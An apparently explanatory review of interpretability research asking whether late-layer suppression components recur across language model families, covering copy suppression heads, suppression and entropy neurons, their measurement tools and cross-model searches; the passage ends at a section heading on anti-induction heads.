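# Do late-layer suppression components recur across language model families and sizes?

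## What the components are and what it means for them to recur

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Late-layer suppression components are parts of the model, close to its output, that lower the probability of particular tokens or the model's overall confidence. Other parts near the output may raise the probability of the same tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that works out what a network's parts compute from their weights and activity, have described three kinds of suppression component in detail: copy suppression heads, suppression neurons and entropy neurons.

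Most of that work used GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019. A family is a set of models of several sizes that share an architecture, a tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) and a training recipe. Later families include Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OPT and Llama from Meta, Phi from Microsoft, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba. A careful study of one model is more useful if the same components appear in others. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if mechanisms are universal, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of circuits and consult it when they study a new model. They argue that long manual work on one model is of little use if every model has its own mechanisms, and that the effort should then go into automated methods.

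### The parts of a transformer

Every model in these families is a transformer, which uses an embedding table to turn each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which read the stream and add their outputs to it. GPT-2 Small, which is used in much of this research, has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position.

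An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Its QK circuit determines where it attends by scoring each earlier position with $q^\top W_{QK} k$, where $q$ is the vector at the current position and $k$ the vector at the earlier one, and turning the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Its OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. The two circuits have separate parameters, so a head can attend to a token because the model is about to predict it and then write a vector to the residual stream that lowers that token's logit.

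An MLP consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, adds a bias and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation $n$. It then adds $n \, w_{out}$ to the stream, where $w_{out}$ is its vector of output weights. The direction of what it adds is therefore fixed, and only the amount varies with the text.

After the last layer comes a final normalization. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns the result into one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

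$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Copy suppression heads and suppression neurons lower selected logits, while entropy neurons rescale all of them together. For example, three candidate tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Lowering the first logit by 2 makes the first two candidates tie at 47%. Halving all three logits instead changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the first candidate is still the most likely, but with a lower probability.

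### Three ways to suppress

A copy suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat, and lowers that token's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Copy Suppression* with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Early layers tend to copy words that have already appeared, so "love" becomes a strong candidate for the next word. The head attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". They mainly study L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), and attribute 76.9% of its effect to copy suppression. They call any attention head that mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens a negative head.

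A suppression neuron is an MLP neuron whose output weights lower the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave most others unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 that suppresses years, lowering the logit of every whole number between 1700 and 2050. After "She was born in", where a year and a place name are both plausible, such a neuron would make all the years somewhat less likely. A prediction neuron does the opposite, raising the logits of a set of related tokens.

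An entropy neuron has large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. It writes into the effective null space, the directions in the residual stream that the unembedding almost ignores. This still makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides by a bigger number and every logit shrinks. Smaller logits spread out the probability distribution, which raises its entropy, hence the name. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later reaches "Mr." again. "Smith" is a good guess, but another name could follow, so lowering its confidence somewhat protects the model from a large error.

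### Tools and test tasks

Three measuring tools recur throughout this literature, and a component can look important under one and negligible under another.

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect on each token by multiplying its output by the unembedding. For a neuron the calculation is $W_U w_{out}$, which needs no text, so researchers can run it over every neuron in a large model. But it ignores changes in the normalization scale, and Stolfo and colleagues point out that it would therefore miss entropy neurons. Researchers who use only this method can count suppression neurons but can't tell what an entropy neuron does.

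The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) used it to follow predictions layer by layer in several families, and found that they stay vague through the early layers and start to become more definite around the middle. For copy suppression, the lens shows which token the model was about to repeat before the head acted.

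Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. The researcher then runs the rest of the model and measures the change in either the loss (the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) or the whole output distribution. This includes effects that pass through the normalization. However, later parts of the model can compensate for the missing component, which is called self-repair. Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. When researchers remove a head that copies "love" forward, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the change in output understates the copying head's contribution.

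Much of the evidence comes from two artificial tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence that names two people and then names one of them again as the giver. For example, it should complete "John and Mary walked into a shop, and Mary handed the basket to" with "John". The usual score is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, a few heads called name mover heads copy "John" to the output, and the negative heads lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. This suppression only hurts performance on IOI. McDougall and colleagues explain it as a general behavior that helps on ordinary text, where naive copying is often wrong.

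The other task is repetition. When a sequence has the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to the token that followed the first A and raises the predicted probability of B. Researchers test for induction heads with a random string of tokens repeated once, so that only the repetition can guide the prediction. An anti-induction head attends to the same token but lowers the probability of B.

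### Four senses of "the same"

Whether a copy suppression head "recurs" in another model is too vague a question to settle by experiment. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four notions of universality: functional (or computational), algorithmic, representational and implementation. Their definitions are general but easy to apply to a head, for example by comparing model A, which has a copy suppression head like L10H7, with model B, which may or may not have one.

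Functional universality means that models give the same outputs for the same inputs. A and B agree in this sense if both finish "All's fair in love and" with the same probabilities for "love" and "war". B could do that without suppressing anything if its early layers copied less strongly.

Algorithmic universality requires A and B to use the same steps: early copying, a look back at the copied word, then a subtraction. If B instead had a neuron that lowered "love" whenever it was the leading candidate, whether or not the word had appeared before, B's output on this prompt could still match A's exactly. Their outputs would differ on a prompt where "love" was the leading candidate but had not yet appeared.

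Representational universality concerns the information the vectors carry. A's head works only if the residual stream at "and" encodes that "love" is the leading candidate. In GPT-2 Small, part of that signal lies along the token's unembedding vector, but McDougall and colleagues found on the IOI task that a part perpendicular to that vector matters slightly more, and they do not know what it represents. B could carry the same information but have no head that acts on it. B could also run the same algorithm on a signal encoded differently, so a test based on unembedding vectors would understate the match.

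Implementation universality is the narrowest of the four in practice. It requires individual components in the two models to have specialized in the same job. If B spreads copy suppression thinly over half a dozen heads, the algorithm recurs but the component does not. Even in GPT-2 Small, a second head, L11H10, also suppresses copies.

All four are matters of degree, as Gurnee and colleagues note, and which of them a study can test depends largely on its method. Scoring heads by how far they lower "John" in the IOI task finds heads with the right behaviour on one kind of sentence, but it can't distinguish a copy suppression head from a head that lowers names for some other reason. Reading the QK and OV circuits gets much closer to the algorithm, but it assumes that the signal takes the expected form.

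### What can vary between models

Gurnee and colleagues also list what a researcher can change when testing for universality. The model can differ in the random seed that sets its starting weights, and in size, hyperparameters and architecture. The data can differ in amount, order and content, and the training in loss function, optimizer, regularization and finetuning. They assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, and use it to get a rough bound on the similarity to expect after bigger ones.

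Pythia is the best controlled of the model families. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. They did this twice, once after removing near-duplicate documents. Differences between Pythia sizes therefore have few possible causes, while a difference between Pythia and GPT-2 has many because nearly everything changes between families. The table lists the design choices that researchers most often have reason to suspect as causes, with clear examples of each.

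| Design choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | Tied: GPT-2, OPT (125M and 350M), Gemma, Llama 3.2 | Untied: Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen3-32B |
| Dropout during training | Yes: GPT-2, OPT | No: Pythia |
| Normalization | LayerNorm: GPT-2, Pythia, OPT | RMSNorm: Llama |
| Function in a plain MLP | GELU: GPT-2, Pythia | ReLU: OPT |
| Attention and MLP within a layer | Sequential: GPT-2, OPT, Llama | Parallel: Pythia |

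A tied model uses the same table to read tokens in and to score possible output tokens, as *onóna* (2026) describes it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists GPT-2 and the two small OPT models as tied and Pythia as untied. Tying may be linked to copy suppression. In a tied model, a token's own vector points toward predicting that token again, and McDougall and colleagues speculate that negative heads might form to cancel this effect. The main objection, which they also give, is that such heads appear in untied models too. In untied models, *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports, a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles.

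Tying also varies with model size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo et al., 2026) reports that the two tables hold over 73.4% of all parameters in the smallest Pythia model but only about 9.2% at 2.8 billion parameters, so sharing one table saves a larger fraction of parameters in small models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) finds that tying is still standard in many small and medium models, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, while several of the largest no longer use it. Comparing a small Llama model with a large one may therefore also mean comparing a tied model with an untied one.

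Dropout switches off random parts of the signal during training, which encourages redundant storage of information. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) applied it at a rate of 0.1 everywhere except the embeddings; Pythia's configuration sets it to zero. Dropout matters mostly for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in dropout, and the version with dropout had a more pronounced null space. The type of normalization should matter less for these neurons. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, but it still divides by the stream's overall size, which is enough for entropy neurons to work.

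The meaning of "suppression neuron" depends on the MLP's design, because the definition looks only at output weights. This is reasonable in a plain MLP, where activations are rarely far below zero. OPT uses ReLU, as *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) describes for the 66-billion-parameter model, and ReLU activations are never negative. GELU activations are at most slightly negative. With either function, a neuron whose output weights point away from the year tokens will lower years whenever it is strongly active. Llama and many other newer models have gated MLPs, in which a second set of input weights multiplies the activation and can flip its sign. The same neuron can then lower years in one sentence and raise them in the next, which makes a count based on output weights alone harder to interpret.

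The last row of the table concerns how attention and the MLP are connected within a layer. In a sequential layer, the MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads. In a parallel layer, such as those in Pythia, both receive the same input, so an MLP neuron in Pythia's last layer cannot respond to a head in that layer. Lad and colleagues class Phi as sequential, but Microsoft's report on the first Phi model describes a parallel arrangement, so an argument that relies on the order of attention and MLP in Phi needs checking.

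### Measuring depth

Layer numbers are not comparable between models with different numbers of layers, so comparisons need relative depth, which is a component's layer index, counted from 0, divided by the index of the last layer. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, L10H7 has a relative depth of 10/11, or about 0.91. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the same relative depth is around layer 43.

The measure is coarse in small models. Moving a head by one layer changes the measure by 0.09 in GPT-2 Small and 0.02 in GPT-2 XL, so two small models can look far apart even when their heads are in neighbouring layers. A bigger model does not always have more layers. Pythia 1B has 16 layers and Pythia 410M has 24, but Pythia 1B is larger because it is wider.

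## The most complete account: one head in GPT-2 Small

Researchers usually judge claims that copy suppression recurs in other models against L10H7, because McDougall and colleagues explained most of what this head does across the whole range of GPT-2 Small's training text. Earlier studies had mostly explained components on one narrow task. The study by McDougall and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and was revised in 2024, grew out of an odd result on the IOI task.

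### Heads that lower the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete IOI sentences. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

To find the heads behind this preference, they used path patching. They ran the model on a sentence such as "Mary and John walked into a shop, and John handed the basket to", but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. If the head had been raising the correct name, the logit difference should fall. It fell sharply for L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the name mover heads. It rose for L10H7 and L11H10, so these two heads had been lowering the logit for "Mary", the correct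 answer.

Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, but they write in the opposite direction. To check that this holds for names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and counted how often the same name was among the top five logits. The name movers scored above 95%. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the negative heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge" against a large loss when it is wrong.

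### The three steps

According to *Copy Suppression*, these heads lower the probability of "Mary" because other heads are already predicting it. The mechanism has three steps: earlier copying, attention and suppression.

In "All's fair in love and", components in the earlier layers copy "love" forward, which makes it a leading candidate in the residual stream at "and". L10H7 computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at the position of "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then turns the vector for "love" into one that points away from the unembedding of "love" and adds it to the stream at "and". The head would have attended little to "love" if the earlier layers had not favored it, and would have had no matching position to attend to if they had favored a word that was not in the prompt.

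On IOI, the name movers do the earlier copying. McDougall and colleagues tested how this copying affects the negative heads by replacing what they receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to the correct name and to the first mention of the other name. The gap in attention shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. So the negative heads suppress "Mary" only because the name movers are promoting it, not because it is the right answer.

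They also looked for the three steps in OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of positions where L10H7 had its largest effect, which account for half of the head's total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions:

- it was among the model's ten leading candidates at the head's input;
- it was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most;
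- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

80% of the sampled cases qualified. In one of them, the text is "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the model leans towards predicting "Adobe" again, but the actual next word is "passwords".

The head's overall benefit is small. Cutting its direct path to the logits raises the average loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03. Cutting the paths that run through later components adds only 0.0016, so the rest of the analysis deals almost entirely with the direct path.

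### Reading the weights

A sample of striking examples can mislead, so the researchers also examined the head's weights, which let them test every token in the vocabulary. For the OV circuit they computed

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, E$$

where $E$ holds each token's effective embedding, meaning its vector after the first MLP has processed it. GPT-2 Small seems to identify tokens by this vector more than by the raw embedding. Subtracting the raw embedding from the stream after the first MLP even lowers the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

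The product is a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. The column for "love" lists how the head would change every token's logit if it attended only to "love", and the diagonal entry is the change for "love" itself. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. A large share of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The result holds fairly well in real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

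The QK circuit needs a different query, because the head is supposed to respond to a prediction and not to the current word. The product is

$$W_U \, W_{QK} \, E$$

The query for each row is a token's unembedding vector, which represents a confident prediction of that token. The key for each column is a token's effective embedding. The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72% of rows. For example, a confident prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love" more strongly than to any of the other 50,256 tokens.

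GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings, so it uses the same vector to read in "love" as to predict it. A head that matched similar vectors, attending from each word to earlier copies of the same word, might therefore produce this number without responding to predictions. To check this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with embeddings as queries instead of unembedding vectors. The median rank of the diagonal entry went from 1 to between 64 and 79, depending on the version of the embedding. By contrast, L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current word, has a median rank of 2 with embeddings as queries and above 1,900 with unembedding vectors.

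This rules out mere matching, but both weight tests use idealized inputs that never occur in a running model. When the researchers reduced L10H7's keys to the effective embedding alone, on the texts where the head matters most, its attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an original average of only 0.21. Real inputs evidently contain something beyond the effective embedding that the head's attention depends on.

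### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They call this a copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and it restricts the head in two ways.

The ablation restricts both what the head writes (the OV side) and which tokens it draws information from (the QK side). A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token, weighted by attention. On the OV side, the ablation keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the unembedding of its source token, and only if that part is negative, so a vector from "love" can lower the logit for "love" but have no other effect. On the QK side, it keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens, and replaces the others with their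 averages.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal output distribution and its distribution after an ablation, which is zero when the two are identical. If $\bar{D}_{CSPA}$ is the average divergence under the preserving ablation and $\bar{D}_{MA}$ the average when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect entirely, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{CSPA}}{\bar{D}_{MA}}$$

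For example, if removing the head shifted the output by 0.100 and the preserving ablation shifted it by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The actual figure is 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of positions where removing the head matters most.

The figure depends a good deal on which parts of the head the ablation keeps and on how one measures the result:

| What the ablation keeps | Measured by | Effect explained |
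|---|---|---|
| Only the lowering of the attended token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only information from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions together | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Only attention driven by the predicted token's unembedding direction | KL divergence | 25% |
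| The same, with related tokens and fitted adjustments added | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is the weakest of the results for copy suppression itself. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the net change in loss but not in the absolute change. L10H7 helps on average, but it is harmful at almost as many positions as it is helpful, and copy suppression explains its effect poorly at the many positions where the head is of little use. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in tokens that were already improbable, which makes an ablation designed around probable tokens look better.

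L10H7's 76.9% is also better compared with other heads' scores than with zero. When the researchers applied the same method to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, L10H7 scored highest, but many heads that clearly aren't copy suppressors still scored above 50%.

The last two rows come from a stricter test of the QK side, which recomputes the head's attention to each token using only the part of the query input that lies along that token's unembedding. This preserves 25% of the effect. The figure rises to 61% when the test also allows for related tokens and fits a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The head does attend to tokens that the model is predicting, as the 95.2% suggests, but the unembedding direction is only part of the signal that determines where it attends.

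Nobody has broken down the remaining 23%, but part of it is probably a looser form of copy suppression. The preserving ablation lets the head suppress only the exact token it attends to. In 42% of cases on real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues speculate that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name. The table fits this reading, since restricting what the head writes removes far more of its effect than restricting where it attends.

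Some of the remainder may be a separate function, but the evidence is thin. In the stricter QK test, 57 of 6,000 cases went badly wrong, and in 39 of them the head attended most to a capitalized word. The researchers interpreted these as copy suppression that their method had failed to detect, not as a separate function.

A head with one main function is unusual in GPT-2 Small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many separate features, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads do more than one thing. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* uses the same technique and gives some independent support for copy suppression, since it lists a family of features that lower the prediction of an earlier token in the context.

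### L11H10, confidence and self-repair

L11H10 has the same function one layer later. It suppresses "love" less once L10H7 has acted, because "love" is then a weaker prediction. If L10H7 is missing, L11H10 partly compensates. This interaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss.

L11H10 also shows how much a head's description depends on the text used to test it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the head's weights into components and tests them on IOI. In the QK circuit, the important components respond to prepositions and verbs on the query side and to names on the key side. In the OV circuit, they concern names and female pronouns. Names are what IOI sentences give the model to copy, so these results don't show that L11H10 specializes in names.

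Both heads make the model less certain. McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of the final output with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help pick the next token. L10H7 raises it most clearly, and L11H10 and L8H10 raise it less. Unlike entropy neurons, these heads raise entropy by suppressing particular leading candidates.

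The results for calibration are similar. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives a token a probability of 70%, and GPT-2 Small is somewhat overconfident. Most heads add to the overconfidence, while L10H7 reduces it. The researchers write that removing L10H7's direct effect would make the model underconfident. This is probably a slip, since removing the effect of a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

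Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues had run into. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. To find out which components make up for the loss, McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. Component $c$'s share of the repair is then

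$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. They contribute only by suppressing "Mary" less once the name movers are gone.

Backup heads also contribute to the repair, but through a different mechanism. They raise the logit of whatever they attend to, and they attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained the model to compensate for missing parts. But copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

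### Three theories of why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces this mechanism, which they acknowledge are speculative. The theories matter for recurrence because they lead to different expectations about which models should have such heads.

One theory is that the heads limit overconfidence. When a token already has a probability near 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right, but keeps increasing the loss if it is wrong. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit a head that formed for another reason and limits overconfidence as a side effect. Every model in the families discussed here learned to predict the next token under the same kind of loss, so if the theory is right, nearly all of them should have some form of suppression. Attention heads need not be the components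 that do it, and a model with strong entropy neurons might need such heads less.

Another theory is that the heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text that has already used them, so early layers can lower the loss by naively copying earlier words. Later heads could then learn to cancel the copies that don't fit. The theory would apply to any model whose early layers copy naively, whatever its architecture, and the heads should form as copying emerges or soon afterwards. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that copying came first in three Pythia models, although the heads they followed suppress the repeated name in IOI, not the correct one. If larger models copy more selectively, these heads should have less to correct.

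The theory about tied embeddings is narrower. It predicts suppression heads in GPT-2 and much weaker ones, or none, in untied models such as Pythia. It also predicts that early in training the heads should mostly attend to the current token, since tied models tend to repeat that token. Untied models have suppression heads too, so tying can't be the whole explanation, but it could still affect the heads' strength. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, all of which have tied embeddings.

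All three theories can explain why L10H7 fails to suppress function words, so this doesn't help choose between them. Seeing "the" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so there is no naive copying to correct. Function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token, so the model predicts them less confidently and is less prone to repeat them under tied embeddings.

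A head may also form for one reason and later be useful for another. For instance, the suppression of related words could have developed long after the head first appeared. So even with a complete description of the finished head, we could not tell which theory is right.

### The limits of one model

Studying GPT-2 Small alone can't separate these theories, because the model meets the conditions of all three. It is small, it copies, it has tied embeddings and it was trained with the usual loss. Telling the theories apart requires models that don't meet some of these conditions, or checkpoints saved during training.

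We also can't tell from one model which details are general to copy suppression and which are specific to L10H7. Other models may not have a single head that does so much of the suppression, acts in the second-to-last layer, or writes output that aligns so closely with the unembedding. Researchers who require all three features will find few copy suppression heads elsewhere, but if they require none, they will find too many, because ordinary heads can also score high on the preserving ablation.

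The account of GPT-2 Small may not extend even to GPT-2 Medium, the next model up in the same family. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the negative head L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium makes the repeated name less likely in IOI, which helps the model, whereas L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small make the correct name less likely. L19H1 could still be performing copy suppression if the earlier layers of GPT-2 Medium favor the repeated name at that point. It could also be using a different mechanism, and determining which would require an analysis of GPT-2 Medium itself.

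## Searching other models for copy suppression heads

No head in another model seems to have a published analysis as thorough as that of L10H7. Researchers have instead taken individual tests from that analysis and run them on every head of a model. Some tests use only the QK or OV weights, and others measure how much a head suppresses one particular token on artificial text. Each test covers only part of the mechanism, so it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

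### The QK test in GPT-2 Medium

McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on all 384 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, looking for heads in which a confident prediction of a token draws attention to that token. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three with the most negative effect on the IOI score. The QK test uses only the QK weights and covers the whole vocabulary, while the IOI test measures only what heads write on sentences about names. Because the two tests are so different, their agreement is good evidence that these two heads attend to predicted tokens and lower those predictions.

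But GPT-2 Medium has tied embeddings, and the researchers report no control like the one that ruled out word matching for L10H7. The IOI result makes word matching unlikely, because IOI sentences end in "to", and a head that matched the current word would attend to an earlier "to" rather than to a name.

If both results hold, neither of these heads can be L19H1, which helps on IOI by suppressing the repeated name. GPT-2 Medium may therefore have some negative heads that suppress the correct name and others that suppress the wrong one.

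Even retraining the same architecture can change what a suppression head attends to. In one of Stanford's versions of GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that, like L10H7, suppresses the correct name less once the name movers are removed. But this head attends equally to the correct name and to the second mention of the other name, whereas L10H7 attends more to the correct name.

### What a negative eigenvalue means

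The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ give a quick summary of any head's OV circuit. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If $W_{OV}$ has an eigenvalue of −2 for some direction, a head that attends to a vector along that direction writes it back doubled and reversed.

To relate this to tokens, researchers use the eigenvalues of the full table $W_U W_{OV} E$. A positive eigenvalue then means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. A negative one means that it lowers them. Suppose that the vocabulary contains only "love" and "war", and take two possible heads:

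$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & -1 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -3 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column lists the changes to the logits of "love" and "war" when the head attends to "love", and the second column lists the changes when it attends to "war". With $M_1$, attending to either token lowers that token's logit by 3 and the other's by 1. The eigenvalues are −4 and −2, as one would expect of a copy suppressor. With $M_2$, both eigenvalues are −2, but attending to "love" raises the logit of "love" by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so if they are all negative, the head lowers the logits of attended tokens on average, but it can still raise individual ones.

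The researchers who described L10H7 repeatedly found heads in Llama models whose $W_{OV}$ had mostly negative eigenvalues, but none showed as clear a pattern as L10H7 when they projected the heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors. Part of the reason may be that Llama's embeddings are untied. The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ alone can be interpreted directly in terms of tokens only if a token's input and output vectors are similar, and in untied models they mostly aren't.

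Even with the full table, eigenvalues are much weaker evidence than the three-step test because they concern only the last step. They don't show that earlier layers had predicted the token or that the head attends to it for that reason. The blog post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* describes a one-layer toy model in which two heads, with copying scores close to −1, attend to the previous few letters and suppress them. These heads can't be correcting an earlier attention layer that copied a letter forward, because the model has no earlier layer. The post's author guesses that they help by ruling out bad choices, which is worthwhile with only six possible tokens and four heads. Ruling out a few tokens would matter much less with a vocabulary of 50,000.

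*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a similar case, which it calls copy suppression, in a small model trained to sort lists. One head copies tokens, and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. Because the two heads work in parallel, the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output and cannot react to it. It seems to fine-tune the copying head's effect. It attends to and suppresses tokens as the definition based on GPT-2 Small requires, but it does not respond to an earlier prediction.

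### A search through six models

Elhelo and Geva (2024) appear to have done the widest search of OV weights, covering six models from four families in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. For each head, they computed a table of how attending to each token affects every token's logit. They took 432 to 450 common words, depending on the tokenizer, and checked whether attending to a word lowers that word's logit more than any other token's. For Llama, a word passed if its logit was among the three lowered most. They counted a head if at least 15% of the words passed, and repeated the test with 113 to 134 first names.

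| Model | Attention heads | Heads that lower common words | Highest score on words | Heads that lower names | Highest score on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 8 | 29% | 23 | 97% |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 7 | not reported | 9 | not reported |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 5 | 41% | 9 | 96% |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 7 | 31% | 7 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 11% | 3 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 2 | 18% | 8 | 66% |

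All six models have heads that would lower a name if they attended to it. Scores for common words are far lower, but this test is stricter than the one for L10H7, which a token passed if it was among the ten most lowered. The best heads in Pythia score at least as high as the best in GPT-2 XL, or very nearly, so untied embeddings don't prevent a head from having this kind of OV circuit. The scores depend on a token's rank, not on how much the head lowers it. A head that lowers "love" by 0.1 scores as well as one that lowers it by 3, as long as every other token falls by less.

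The low numbers for Llama are weak evidence that larger or newer models have few suppression heads. The same search also found hardly any heads that *raise* the word they attend to: two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in the 70B model, compared with 35 in GPT-2 XL. Yet the 8B model was right every time on simple prompts to repeat a word. When Elhelo and Geva removed the 150 heads with the highest copying scores, its accuracy fell to 6%, while removing 150 random heads made no difference. Only two of the 150 high-scoring heads had passed the 15% cutoff. Either those two do nearly all the copying or, more plausibly, many heads below the cutoff also copy. The cutoff is probably just as unreliable for identifying suppression heads.

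Vocabulary size is a likely cause. Llama 3.1 has about 130,000 tokens, while the other models have about 50,000. Elhelo and Geva list eleven tokens for "love" in Llama, including capitalized forms and translations such as "amour", but only three in GPT-2. If a head lowered all eleven, the exact token would often not be among the three it lowered most. L10H7 often lowers a related token more than the one it attends to, so a copy suppression head could plausibly fail this way.

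Tied embeddings could cause errors in the other direction. Elhelo and Geva worried that their scores might reflect similarities between token vectors rather than anything the heads had learned, so they tested random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. No random matrices passed in the five models with untied embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the only model with tied embeddings, five passed, compared with 250 real heads that passed for at least one tested relation. If tying is the cause, it inflates the count only slightly here and can't account for most of the name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 XL.

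Many heads in this search also suppress something other than copies. In Phi-2, 29 heads suppress the comparative form of an adjective they attend to, such as "bigger" for "big". In GPT-2 XL, 19 heads suppress the capital of a country they attend to. A head with a strongly suppressive OV circuit is therefore not necessarily a copy suppression head.

The search also doesn't cover the QK circuit. Elhelo and Geva did compare their scores with what the heads write on real prompts, such as "This is a document about" followed by a name. For name suppression, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 in the five models for which they give figures. But they took each head's output at the position of the name itself, so the comparison can't show whether a head attends to an earlier name because the model is about to repeat it.

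### Anti-induction heads

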